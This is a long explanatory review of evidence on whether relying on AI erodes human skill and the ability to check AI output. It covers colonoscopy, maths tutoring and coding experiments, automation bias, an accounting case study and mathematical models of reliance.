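Trainees who have had AI from the start might never learn to search the bowel properly, as experienced doctors did before AI arrived. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raise this worry in another letter about the Polish study. They argue that doctors with AI wait for its cues instead of searching systematically, so trainees may not develop the visual habits of the best endoscopists. They were also concerned about serrated lesions, which are flat and easy to miss.

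The one study that tested AI-trained doctors without AI found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six doctors from a single Polish centre, three trained with detection software and three without. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training, and the study covered the first 1,000 that each did afterwards without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. For sessile lesions, the hard-to-see kind that had worried the letter writers, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have taken about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although the records lacked this time for 38% of patients.

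The study included 6,000 patients but compared only three AI-trained doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a 5-point gap between two groups of three could easily reflect who happened to be in them. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outscored the other three, this would happen by chance one time in 20 if the type of training made no difference. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random, their mentors may have taught them differently, and there are no records of how well they detected adenomas during training. The study makes it less likely that AI always keeps trainees from developing skill, but it is weak evidence that AI makes them better.

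The software often raises false alarms, so a trainee has to look closely at each box to decide whether it contains a polyp. To explain the result, Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that this taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully, and that the habit lasted after the boxes were gone. If so, the trainees did as much of the work with AI as before, or even more.

A surgical experiment found a similar result. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, published in 2026, trainees used a surgical robot to practise stitching a wound in a kidney outside the body. Here too, the trainees made every stitch themselves, but some saw an AI display of the path an expert's instruments would follow. These trainees kept their lead over the others in three sessions without the guidance, and did better on six key measures at the final test.

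In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when students can easily have a chatbot do their work. They ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn term of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

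During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while the tutor group showed no such loss. These percentages are relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 both times, the chatbot group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the tutor group about 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam.

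Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". They assigned the groups at random and included one without AI, so a change in season or in the mix of students can't explain the result, whereas similar changes might explain the result in Poland. But the students were learning new material, so the experiment shows never-skilling rather than deskilling.

The tutor group's practice scores revealed little about what the students had learned. These students did far better than anyone else while they had help, but on the exam they did no better than students who had practised from a textbook. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both kinds of AI were teaching maths very well. The exam also shows that the harm came from how students used the model, since both AI groups had GPT-4. The experiment's main limits are that it covered a few sessions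 at one school and used a model from 2023. Students who can see that they have fallen behind might also catch up before the end of the year, which a single exam wouldn't show.

*Borrowed or kept?*, a 2026 writing experiment, found a similar difference between ways of using AI among people who weren't learning a school subject. Twenty minutes after the writing session, participants who had been told to adopt the AI's text reasoned worse without AI than people who had never used it. Participants who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did no worse than people without it. After only twenty minutes, the difference could as easily be a temporary lack of engagement as a loss of ability. The much-cited essay-writing study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) doesn't show lasting loss either, because it used EEG to record brain activity while people wrote, and only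 18 of its 54 participants returned for the session in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it.

### Who loses skill, how fast, and whether it returns

The evidence of harm is strongest for learners who let AI do the part of the work that would have taught them. They can fall behind within a few lessons. Learners seem much safer when they still have to produce the answer or make the judgement themselves, and some may learn more than they would have without AI. The evidence for experienced professionals is weaker and mixed. One study found a sizeable decline that may have had causes other than AI. Two others found no decline in unaided work, though neither could have ruled out a small one.

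The speed of the fall in Poland is a reason to doubt that lack of practice caused it. The doctors had used AI for about three months and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. Under those conditions, people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the fall, it more likely made the doctors less watchful, which can happen in weeks and may reverse just as quickly. The distinction matters less for patients, because the doctor misses adenomas either way.

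None of these studies showed that a lost skill comes back. To show that, researchers would have to test people before they had AI, find that the same people had become worse, and keep testing them after the AI was gone. The Norwegian trial tested people in the right order but found no clear loss, so it could not show recovery. It should also be easier for a veteran to regain a skill than for a student who used a chatbot to learn it for the first time.

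None of the colonoscopy studies could have detected the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators, because the doctors never stopped practising. Even with the software on, they had to steer the camera, watch the screen and decide what to remove. The radiologist who signs most of her tool's findings without a closer look does far less of her task herself. If she continues for years, her position will be more like that of the staff at one accounting firm, who left a whole part of their work to software, than that of any doctor in these studies.

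## Do people also get worse at noticing the AI's mistakes and their own decline?

People who become worse at a task don't always become worse at checking the AI's work on it. A pupil who has forgotten how to solve a quadratic equation can still put the AI's answer into the equation and see whether the two sides match. So the lower exam marks in Turkey and the lower detection rates in Poland don't show that anyone became worse at checking AI.

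*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) leaves the same gap. In one of its experiments, 61% of the people who had an AI assistant said they used it mainly to get answers directly. When these people later worked alone, they solved a smaller share of the problems than everyone else, and a smaller share than they had solved in a test beforehand. They also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 7% among people who hadn't used AI. People who give up sooner on hard problems may also give up sooner on checking an answer that looks slightly wrong, but the experiment scored only how well people solved problems.

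To measure how well people check AI answers, researchers need answers they already know to be right or wrong. They have to count how many wrong answers a person rejects and how many right ones she rejects by mistake. Suppose an AI writes 100 summaries and 10 of them contain an error. One editor rejects 8 of the 10 bad summaries and 5 of the 90 good ones. Another rejects 8 of the bad ones and 72 of the good ones. Both catch 80% of the errors, but the second would have done about as well by rejecting 80% of the summaries at random. To find out whether using AI makes editors worse at checking, researchers would have to test them before and after a period of use and compare them with editors who worked without it. Few studies measure checking directly, and even fewer use a design close to this one.

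### Skilled people who follow a wrong cue

The oldest experiments on checking come from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes one that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1992. Pilots in a simulator had to deal with an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

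Automation bias is following an automated cue despite contrary evidence that one has or could easily consult. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form from a strong one. Suppose an automated checklist wrongly calls for a pilot to shut down the good engine. In the weak form, he complies without looking at the instruments, which resembles complacency and may amount to negligence. In the strong form, he sees that the instruments contradict the checklist but complies anyway, because he gives the system's advice more authority than the evidence.

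The radiologist shows weak automation bias if she signs a finding without looking at a scan that would have contradicted it. If she sees a suspicious shadow that the tool has not marked and signs anyway, that may be strong automation bias, or it may be reasonable. In her first months with the tool, it was right on 13 of the 16 scans on which they differed, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer. Deferring becomes a bias when she trusts the tool more than its record warrants, for example if she still deferred in such cases after the new scanner had made the tool less accurate.

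Failing to check an AI's advice and trusting it too much seem to have partly different causes. Jovchevski and colleagues report work by Linda Skitka and others on whether people obey a computer because they think it decides better than they do. When all the contrary information was in plain view, that belief strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation. When people had to find the information themselves, the belief mattered less, and their attention and effort mattered more. This suggests that telling someone who has stopped opening the scans that the AI is fallible may not help much.

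A system can also mislead people by failing to alert them to a problem. An autopilot may let a plane drift from its altitude without sounding an alert, and a pilot who relies on alerts may not correct the drift even though his altimeter shows it. Similarly, if an AI doesn't flag a tumour, the radiologist has no flag to disagree with and will find the tumour only if she searches the scan herself.

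Skill alone doesn't protect people from automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow the AI, but in a 1998 study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem when the system gave no alert. Because none of these experiments followed the same people through months of working with a system, they show that capable people can check badly, but not that their checking gets worse with use.

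People do respond to an AI's mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how many mistakes an AI tool made and then measured how much people would bid to use it. The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The experiment didn't find that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. The bids measure how people respond to mistakes, but not how many they would find on their own.

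### Learning to code without learning to debug

Programming offers a more direct measure, because exams already have a type of question that tests the ability to find errors in code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half worked alone, and the other half had a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

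Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and debugging, which means finding out what is wrong with code and why. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code.

According to Anthropic's summary, the programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but a gap of either size is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 52 programmers, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, although the summary describes the group as "mostly junior". Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

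The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and learned to debug by fixing them. They had not planned this breakdown in advance, and each group had only 26 people, so the evidence is tentative. Debugging also differs somewhat from checking. People answering a question about a bug know there is something to find, whereas a programmer who reviews an AI's code at work often doesn't know whether it contains a mistake.

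Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
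| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups average 33% and the other three average 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. The four people who used the AI to troubleshoot or verify their work scored lowest and were also the slowest. They had handed over the checking as well as some of the coding.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that AI use during learning lowers later performance, but it also notes that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the effect is concentrated.

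None of the programmers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill with it to lose. The experiment shows that never-skilling can occur in less than an hour and can affect skills needed to check code. A programmer who lets an AI write her first program with a new library will probably be less able to review the second. The results don't show whether a programmer with ten years of Trio experience would get worse at reviewing Trio code after letting an AI write her code for a year.

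### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested the same people repeatedly over a month, though on news rather than an AI's errors. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged which of four news headlines with pictures were real and which two were fabricated. They discussed each item with a chatbot, judged it again, and then judged new items without help. The results cover the 67 people who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

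Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the fall came from fabricated items, which people increasingly took to be real. Their accuracy on real news hardly changed, whereas it should have risen if they had only become more trusting. They had therefore become worse at telling real news from fake.

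The participants also judged four items at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot. The fall on these items over the month was only 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Lasting damage to people's judgement should have shown up here too. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall came at least partly from short-term dependency or tiredness right after the conversations, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The study had no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to boredom.

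The chatbot was also unusually reliable. Before the study, the researchers tried it on 55 items and dropped the six it got wrong. When participants' first judgement was mistaken, they changed it in 81% of the conversations, and they were nearly always right to do so. They had little reason to practise doubting the chatbot, and we can't tell from the study whether they would have noticed if it had started making mistakes.

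### A loss that stayed hidden for years

Whether people notice their own decline is harder to study, because researchers rarely know in advance who will decline. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) came across a case while interviewing staff at a Finnish IT services firm about automation in general, and they describe it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. The firm had almost 1,000 employees, and for more than a decade its accountants had used specialised software to manage its fixed assets, which are long-lived possessions such as machinery. Accountants have to spread the cost of each asset over the years it is used, take it off the books when the firm gets rid of it, and report the figures for tax. The software handled nearly all of this automatically.

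In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system that didn't handle fixed assets automatically. The accountants had to work out the figures themselves, usually in a spreadsheet, and found that they had lost some of their expertise. They thought they would probably make mistakes in work that an accountant can be legally responsible for.

While the software ran, nobody had a reason to notice the accountants' loss of skill, because the accounts came out the same whether or not the accountants could have produced them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call such a loss latent, and they distinguish knowing what something is from knowing how to do it. An accountant may remember what it means to write off an asset but forget the steps. She can still talk about her work as competently as before, so she and her manager probably won't suspect anything until she has to write one off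 without the software.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to build a model of how this happens. As people rely more on automation, they and their organisation become complacent. They follow what the software is doing less closely, make less effort to maintain their competence, and assess the software's output less carefully. One accountant told the researchers that when a task is automated, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". In this model, complacency weakens task skill and checking at the same time, and workers and managers may not acknowledge either loss.

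The evidence for the model is thin. The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked for the company that sold the software. Only three of the 13 people in the first round mentioned the software, and only two of those three worked on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived or while they were using it. Some of their difficulty in 2015 may have come from doing much more work under a new system rather than from lost skill. The accounting manager still thought well of the old software. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that he believed complacency had simply caught his team off guard.

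The software in this case made no errors for the accountants to miss. The firm removed it, and everyone noticed at once. If it had instead started miscalculating the tax figures after an update, the accountants would have had the same gap in their knowledge but much less warning of it.

### Confidence as a guide

A user can interpret how often she disagrees with an AI only if she knows how accurate she is herself. People may have some sense of their own accuracy. In the Trio experiment, the programmers who had worked without AI rated their own learning higher than the AI users did, so the AI users seem to have realised that they had learned less. But Shen and Tamkin asked them after the quiz, and scoring 50% on a quiz is a strong hint that one has learned little, while few workplaces give such quizzes.

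People who have used AI seem to be worse at judging how much it helps them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first did a few tasks with AI and others did them alone. The first group then chose AI for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% in the second group, although AI saved them no time or effort on average. Trying AI made them more inclined to use it but didn't give them a more accurate idea of its benefits. However, the experiment concerned speed and effort, and people who misjudge how long a task takes may still recognize whether the answer is right.

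For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university in three waves over about six months, with 21 people in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. The survey included four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. People who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

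Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest, which would be 11 people in a group of 23. Belief that the solution was correct was about 82% on the hardest problem, 34.6 percentage points above accuracy. Fewer people, 68.1% in the third wave, thought they could prove it was correct. Hümmer and colleagues describe this confidence as declining and argue that the hard part of working with AI is now verifying solutions rather than producing them.

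Their results do suggest that people overestimated how well they had done on the hardest problem, but the figures are a poor guide to whether anyone got worse at checking. The people who answered were partly different in each wave, the researchers ran no significance tests, and the study had no group without AI. The researchers also measured confidence rather than ability, since nobody had to produce the proofs or find an error in a solution. If 68% of people say they could verify an answer that only 48% got right, a fall in confidence might mean they were becoming more realistic. It would be more worrying if confidence had stayed high while ability fell, but a survey of confidence alone can't show that.

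### What is shown and what is inferred

Some researchers already treat the loss of checking ability as established. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the mental capacities people need to supervise it, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is about agents, which carry out many steps on their own while a person is supposed to keep watch. Much of the evidence they cite is about lost skill, weaker critical thinking or brain activity, rather than the share of AI errors that people catch. They also report that experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are a good reason to worry about how people check agents now, but showing a decline would require knowing how well the same programmers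 checked before they started using agents.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the claim more cautiously in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They write that people who depend on AI risk losing skill and motivation, which could make them less able to judge how far to trust it and so lead them to depend on it more. This hypothesis fits the evidence well, since each part of it has some support.

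The best-supported finding is that people who let an AI do the work while they are learning don't acquire the skill, and in the Trio experiment this seems to have included the skill of finding errors. It is also well established that skilled people often follow a wrong cue, even when they have lost no skill. The claim that veterans can no longer recognise an AI's mistakes after years of relying on it is an inference from these findings. The inference is reasonable for code and scans, where finding errors takes much the same knowledge as doing the work. It is weaker for a task like solving the quadratic equation, where anyone who can do the arithmetic can test the answer.

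The claim that people fail to notice their own decline is also mainly an inference, drawn from one company's accountants and from studies in which people misjudged what AI had done for them. Experiments already support the worry that the radiologist will sign a wrong finding without looking. The worry that she might one day look carefully and still miss the tumour is based on what is known about practice, and it hasn't yet been tested on anyone like her.

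## How can small, sensible increases in reliance end in lasting loss of skill?

According to the account of the Finnish accounting firm, relying on software weakened the staff's skill, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. Nobody measured both effects as they happened. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes such a loop with two equations. They show where the loop leads if people behave this way, and which assumptions that result depends on, but they can't show that people do behave this way.

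### Two quantities that change each other

The model describes a learner who steadily gets similar tasks, such as homework problems. It tracks her skill, s, and the share of tasks she delegates to an AI, r (for reliance). Both run from 0 to 1. At s = 1 she does the task as well as it can be done, and at r = 0.3 the AI does three tasks in every ten. The AI's skill, a, is on the same scale as hers.

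An outside evaluator, such as a teacher, scores each piece of work by its loss, which is 0 for perfect work and (1 − s)² for work done with skill s. A learner with a skill of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.36. An AI with a skill of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, so its work is better than hers.

The first equation gives the speed at which her skill changes:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − r)(1 − s) − Δ × r × s]

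The first term in the square brackets is learning from practice, which is larger when she does more of the tasks herself (1 − r) and has more left to learn (1 − s). The second term is decay, which is larger when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. The constant Δ sets the strength of decay. With Δ = 2, someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates everything loses skill twice as fast as she would gain it by doing everything herself. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near those limits. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical convenience and don't claim that human learning has exactly this form.

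The second equation gives the speed at which her reliance changes:

rate of change of r = κ × r(1 − r) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

The square brackets now hold her loss minus the AI's. When the AI does better work than she does, this difference is positive and she delegates more; otherwise she delegates less. The constant κ sets how quickly she adapts. The factor r(1 − r) keeps the share she delegates between 0 and 1, and also means that a learner who delegates nothing never starts. She responds only to the quality of the current work and doesn't plan ahead.

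### A fixed share and a share that adapts

Suppose first that a teacher fixes the share of tasks the learner delegates, r, so that only the first equation matters. Skill then settles where practice and decay balance, at (1 − r) / (1 − r + Δr). With Δ = 2, skill settles at about 0.54 if she always delegates 30% of tasks, and at about 0.33 if she delegates half. Her starting skill and the quality of the AI don't affect these levels. She loses a limited amount of skill under the rule, and would regain it if the teacher lifted the rule and she stopped delegating.

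Once she chooses the share herself, in response to results, her skill no longer settles at a middle level. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the model then has two stable outcomes. She either reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or has no skill and delegates everything. The model also has an unstable equilibrium between these outcomes, where her skill equals the AI's. With an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, she delegates a third of her tasks at that point, but almost any small change sends her towards one of the two stable outcomes.

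Which one she reaches depends on where she starts. Each level of skill has a tipping share, and she ends with full skill if she delegates less than this and with none if she delegates more. With an AI skill of 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, the tipping share for a learner with a skill of 0.4 is about 24%.

The following paths come from solving the equations numerically for three learners who all start with a skill of 0.4. The first never uses AI, the second starts by delegating 20% of her tasks to it, and the third starts by delegating 30%. The unit of time is arbitrary and could be a week or a year.

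| Time | Skill without AI | Skill, starting at 20% delegated | Share delegated | Skill, starting at 30% delegated | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 11% | 0.23 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.11 | over 99% |

The learner who starts at 20% delegates a little more at first, because the AI's work is better than hers. But she still practises enough to catch up with it at about time 2, and from then on she delegates less and less.

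The learner who starts at 30% also improves at first. Her skill peaks at about 0.43 at time 1.7, when she is delegating 40% of her tasks and her skill is decaying as fast as practice builds it. As her skill then falls, the AI's advantage over her grows, so she increases her delegation faster and practices even less. Her skill falls only because she keeps adjusting how much she delegates in response to results. If the teacher had kept her delegating 30% of her tasks, she would have ended at 0.54, above the AI.

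None of her adjustments is a mistake by the standard she is using, because her skill is below the AI's the whole time and the AI does every extra task she delegates better than she would have. Her early progress also hides the problem. A test at time 1.7 would show that she had improved since she began, but only a comparison with the learner who never used AI would show how much more skill she would have gained without it.

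Someone who saw only the finished work would have even less reason to worry. At the start, the average loss on her work, including the tasks the AI did, is 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the learner without AI. It ends at 0.25, the AI's own level, so her work looks better after she has lost her skill than it did before. The learner without AI overtakes her after about a quarter of a time unit and has a loss of about 0.01 by time 10. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts below the AI's level and uses it will, from some point on, do worse work than if she had never had it. This is true even of the learner who keeps her skill, though for her the gap eventually closes.

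### Why a better AI is riskier for skill

In the model, a better AI improves the work now but makes reliance riskier, because it lowers the tipping share. Raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the tipping share for a learner with a skill of 0.4 from about 24% to about 5%. The learner who started at 20% and reached full skill with the weaker AI would lose all skill with the better one.

The AI's skill appears only in the second equation, so a better AI doesn't make a learner forget faster. It does widen the gap between her work and the AI's, so she increases her delegation faster. She must also reach a higher level before her own work is better than the AI's and she starts to delegate less, and she has less practice to help her get there. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the tipping share never rises as the AI improves. It is close to 100% for an almost useless AI and close to zero for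 an almost perfect one, so for every learner who delegates at all, some AI is good enough to make her lose her skill.

The radiologist is an extreme case. Suppose her 85 correct scans in 100 and the tool's 95 correspond to skills of 0.85 and 0.95. This is only a rough conversion, since guessing would get many yes-or-no questions right. With the same constants as before, the tipping share is then below 3%, so she would start to lose her skill if she delegated one scan in thirty. Learning slows near the top of the scale, so even without AI she would take about 14.5 time units to get from 0.85 to 0.95, whereas the learner in the table needed about 0.7 to get from 0.4 to 0.5.

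Beginners are also at greater risk, because the tipping share is lower for people with less skill. But heavy enough delegation leads even experts to the low-skill outcome, unless their skill is perfect.

An AI can also improve while someone is using it. Huang and Vishnoi ran a version of their model in which the AI's skill keeps growing, and found that a learner who would have been safe with the original AI can end up on the wrong side of the boundary without changing her habits. The learner who started at 20% has a skill of 0.50 at time 2 and delegates a quarter of her tasks. If a new release raised the AI's skill to 0.7 then, her tipping share would drop to about 8%. She would lose her skill and have little to fall back on if the AI later got worse.

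### How much of the result is built in

The model assumes that only delegation reduces skill, so a learner who works without AI always reaches maximum skill and, given enough time, overtakes any imperfect AI. Much of the long-run loss in quality follows from this assumption, because the AI user is compared with someone who is bound to become perfect.

Suppose instead that practice could take a learner only to 0.45, and that the AI's skill is 0.5. The AI would always do better work than she does, so she would delegate more and more wherever she started. The high-skill outcome would no longer exist, and she would certainly lose her skill. But her work would end at the AI's level, which is better than she could have managed alone. The radiologist may be in this position, if 85 scans in 100 is about the best she will ever do, but a school pupil learning algebra probably isn't. So the prediction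 that sensible steps can end in lost skill holds in more cases than the prediction that they end in worse work.

The prediction of lost skill depends on the decay term. In the main version, skill under full delegation falls to zero, which is implausible for a doctor with decades of experience. Huang and Vishnoi's general equations allow for a minimum skill level, and the low-skill outcome is then at that minimum.

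Delegating a task also may not always erode skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' skill at mathematical operations and problem solving. It also cites contrary evidence, including a study in which people who habitually navigated by GPS had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. The model has only one kind of task, so it can't represent the difference between a pupil who delegates long division and spends the time on harder problems and one who delegates everything.

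For the same reason, the learner can't choose which tasks to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi allow the AI to be better at some tasks than others, but they reduce these differences to an average, and the learner still delegates a random share of tasks. The radiologist is more selective, because she studies the scans that puzzle her and signs off on the rest. This could protect her skill if hard scans teach her the most, but it could also leave her badly prepared for a tumour on a scan that looks easy.

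In the main version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, the learner gains no skill from a delegated task. Yet some programmers in the Trio experiment asked the AI for explanations and scored well afterwards. Huang and Vishnoi also tested a version in which studying the AI's work pulls the learner's skill towards the AI's skill, a, with strength β. Under full delegation, the learner's skill then settles at βa / (β + Δ) instead of zero. With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this is about 0.17 if β is 1 and 0.25 if β is 2.

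They correctly describe the low-skill outcome as persisting, but how low it is depends on β. If β were 8, the learner would end at 0.40, where the learners in the table began, so she would have neither gained nor lost skill. If someone is already more skilled than the AI, learning from it also pulls her skill down towards the AI's.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who learn both by staying involved in tasks the AI does and by taking over when it can't be relied on. If the AI never works, they have little to learn from it, and if it never fails, they get little practice at working alone. As the AI fails less often, they therefore need to be more involved to maintain their skill. This is a second way a better AI could be worse for skill, even if people don't choose to delegate more.

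*Knowing who does better work.* The learner in the main version always knows how her work compares with the AI's, because the evaluator accurately reports the quality of both. She loses her skill anyway, so accurate feedback on current work isn't enough to protect it. Real users are less well informed. In one of the experiments described earlier, people who had tried AI kept choosing it for easy tasks where it saved them no time or effort.

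To see what such mistakes would do, Huang and Vishnoi replaced the AI's true skill in the second equation with the skill the learner believes it has. Overrating the AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely, and underrating it makes that outcome less likely. If the learner believes the AI's skill is 0.7 when it is really 0.5, her tipping share falls to 5%, the same as if it really were 0.7, but her work will end at the 0.5 level. A learner with a skill of 0.6 would even delegate more to this AI, although it is less skilled than she is.

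Huang and Vishnoi also added random errors to the learner's comparison, and in one version made the errors larger for less skilled learners, who may find it harder to judge the AI's work. The two outcomes remained, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. This version comes closest to modelling the ability to check the AI's work, but its errors are equally likely to favour the AI or the learner. Someone who misses more of the AI's mistakes as her skill fades would overrate it more and more, which should speed up her decline. Huang and Vishnoi tested a constant bias, but not one that grows as skill is lost, and they leave reviewing and verifying the AI's work to future research.

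The quality of an AI's work sometimes depends on its user's instructions. When Huang and Vishnoi made the AI's results depend partly on the learner's skill, beginners got less out of it and so had less reason to delegate. They could start by delegating a higher share of the work without being trapped. Some skilled users were at greater risk, because they got better work out of the AI and so had more reason to keep using it. This version may fit an essay-writing assistant that needs good prompts better than software that reads a scan without help.

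### What the model has to do with people

Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted their model to human data, and they present it as a guide to the kinds of outcome that are possible. To illustrate how researchers could estimate its constants, they use made-up figures for a learner who does 50 tasks in each of four periods. Her delegation rises from 20% to 38% and her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the AI's skill is 0.8, her tipping share in the fitted model is below 10%, so the model predicts that she will keep losing skill. The example shows that the calculation works, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

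To test the model on real data, researchers would have to randomly choose some tasks that people must do without AI. If learners chose those tasks themselves, they might pick the easy ones and look more skilled than they are. If early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who began equally skilled, that would be evidence against the model.

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes the closest human data, a survey in which Subramanya and colleagues questioned office workers twice. Heavier use of AI went with greater dependence on it, and greater dependence went with a stronger feeling of having lost skill. A loop would produce this pattern, but people who already doubted their ability may have turned to AI for that reason. The survey also measured only how people felt about their skill, not the skill itself.

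Other models also predict that AI reduces skill, but they add little evidence. For instance, *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) predicts that more AI assistance leaves a workforce less skilled in the long run. This follows directly from the model's assumptions that AI assistance is a perfect substitute for a worker's effort and that skill depends on effort.

### A model in which AI can also raise ability

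In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model general mental ability rather than skill at one task, and leave open whether AI helps or harms it. Their model tracks fluid ability, which is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is knowledge built up through learning. Each supports the other. AI can strengthen or weaken that support, and can also change how well each ability sustains itself.

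In one set of calculations, AI makes fluid ability, or reasoning, harder to sustain but also helps people turn it into knowledge. The harm is fixed, with a maximum of 0.5 times the normal strength of the process it affects. If the benefit, measured the same way, is below 0.5, both abilities end up lower than they would have been without AI. If it is between 0.5 and about 0.95, knowledge ends up higher but reasoning still ends up lower. With a larger benefit, people gain enough knowledge to raise their reasoning above that level too. At a benefit of 1.2, reasoning gains about 2 points and knowledge about 12, on a scale like an IQ test's.

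The model also has a counterpart to the low-skill outcome. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, the stable state disappears beyond a certain level of AI capability, and nothing stops the decline. As AI approaches that level, people recover ever more slowly from small setbacks.

Nobody in this model decides how much to delegate, so it can't show how sensible choices add up to a loss of skill. It does show that much depends on whether using AI improves or harms people's abilities. Huang and Vishnoi mostly assume that delegating harms them. Jolakoski and colleagues don't measure the effect either. They test a range of values for it, and they know of no data tracking people's abilities over several years of steady AI use that could be used to estimate the real values.

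## Can deference stay rational when it changes the person who defers?

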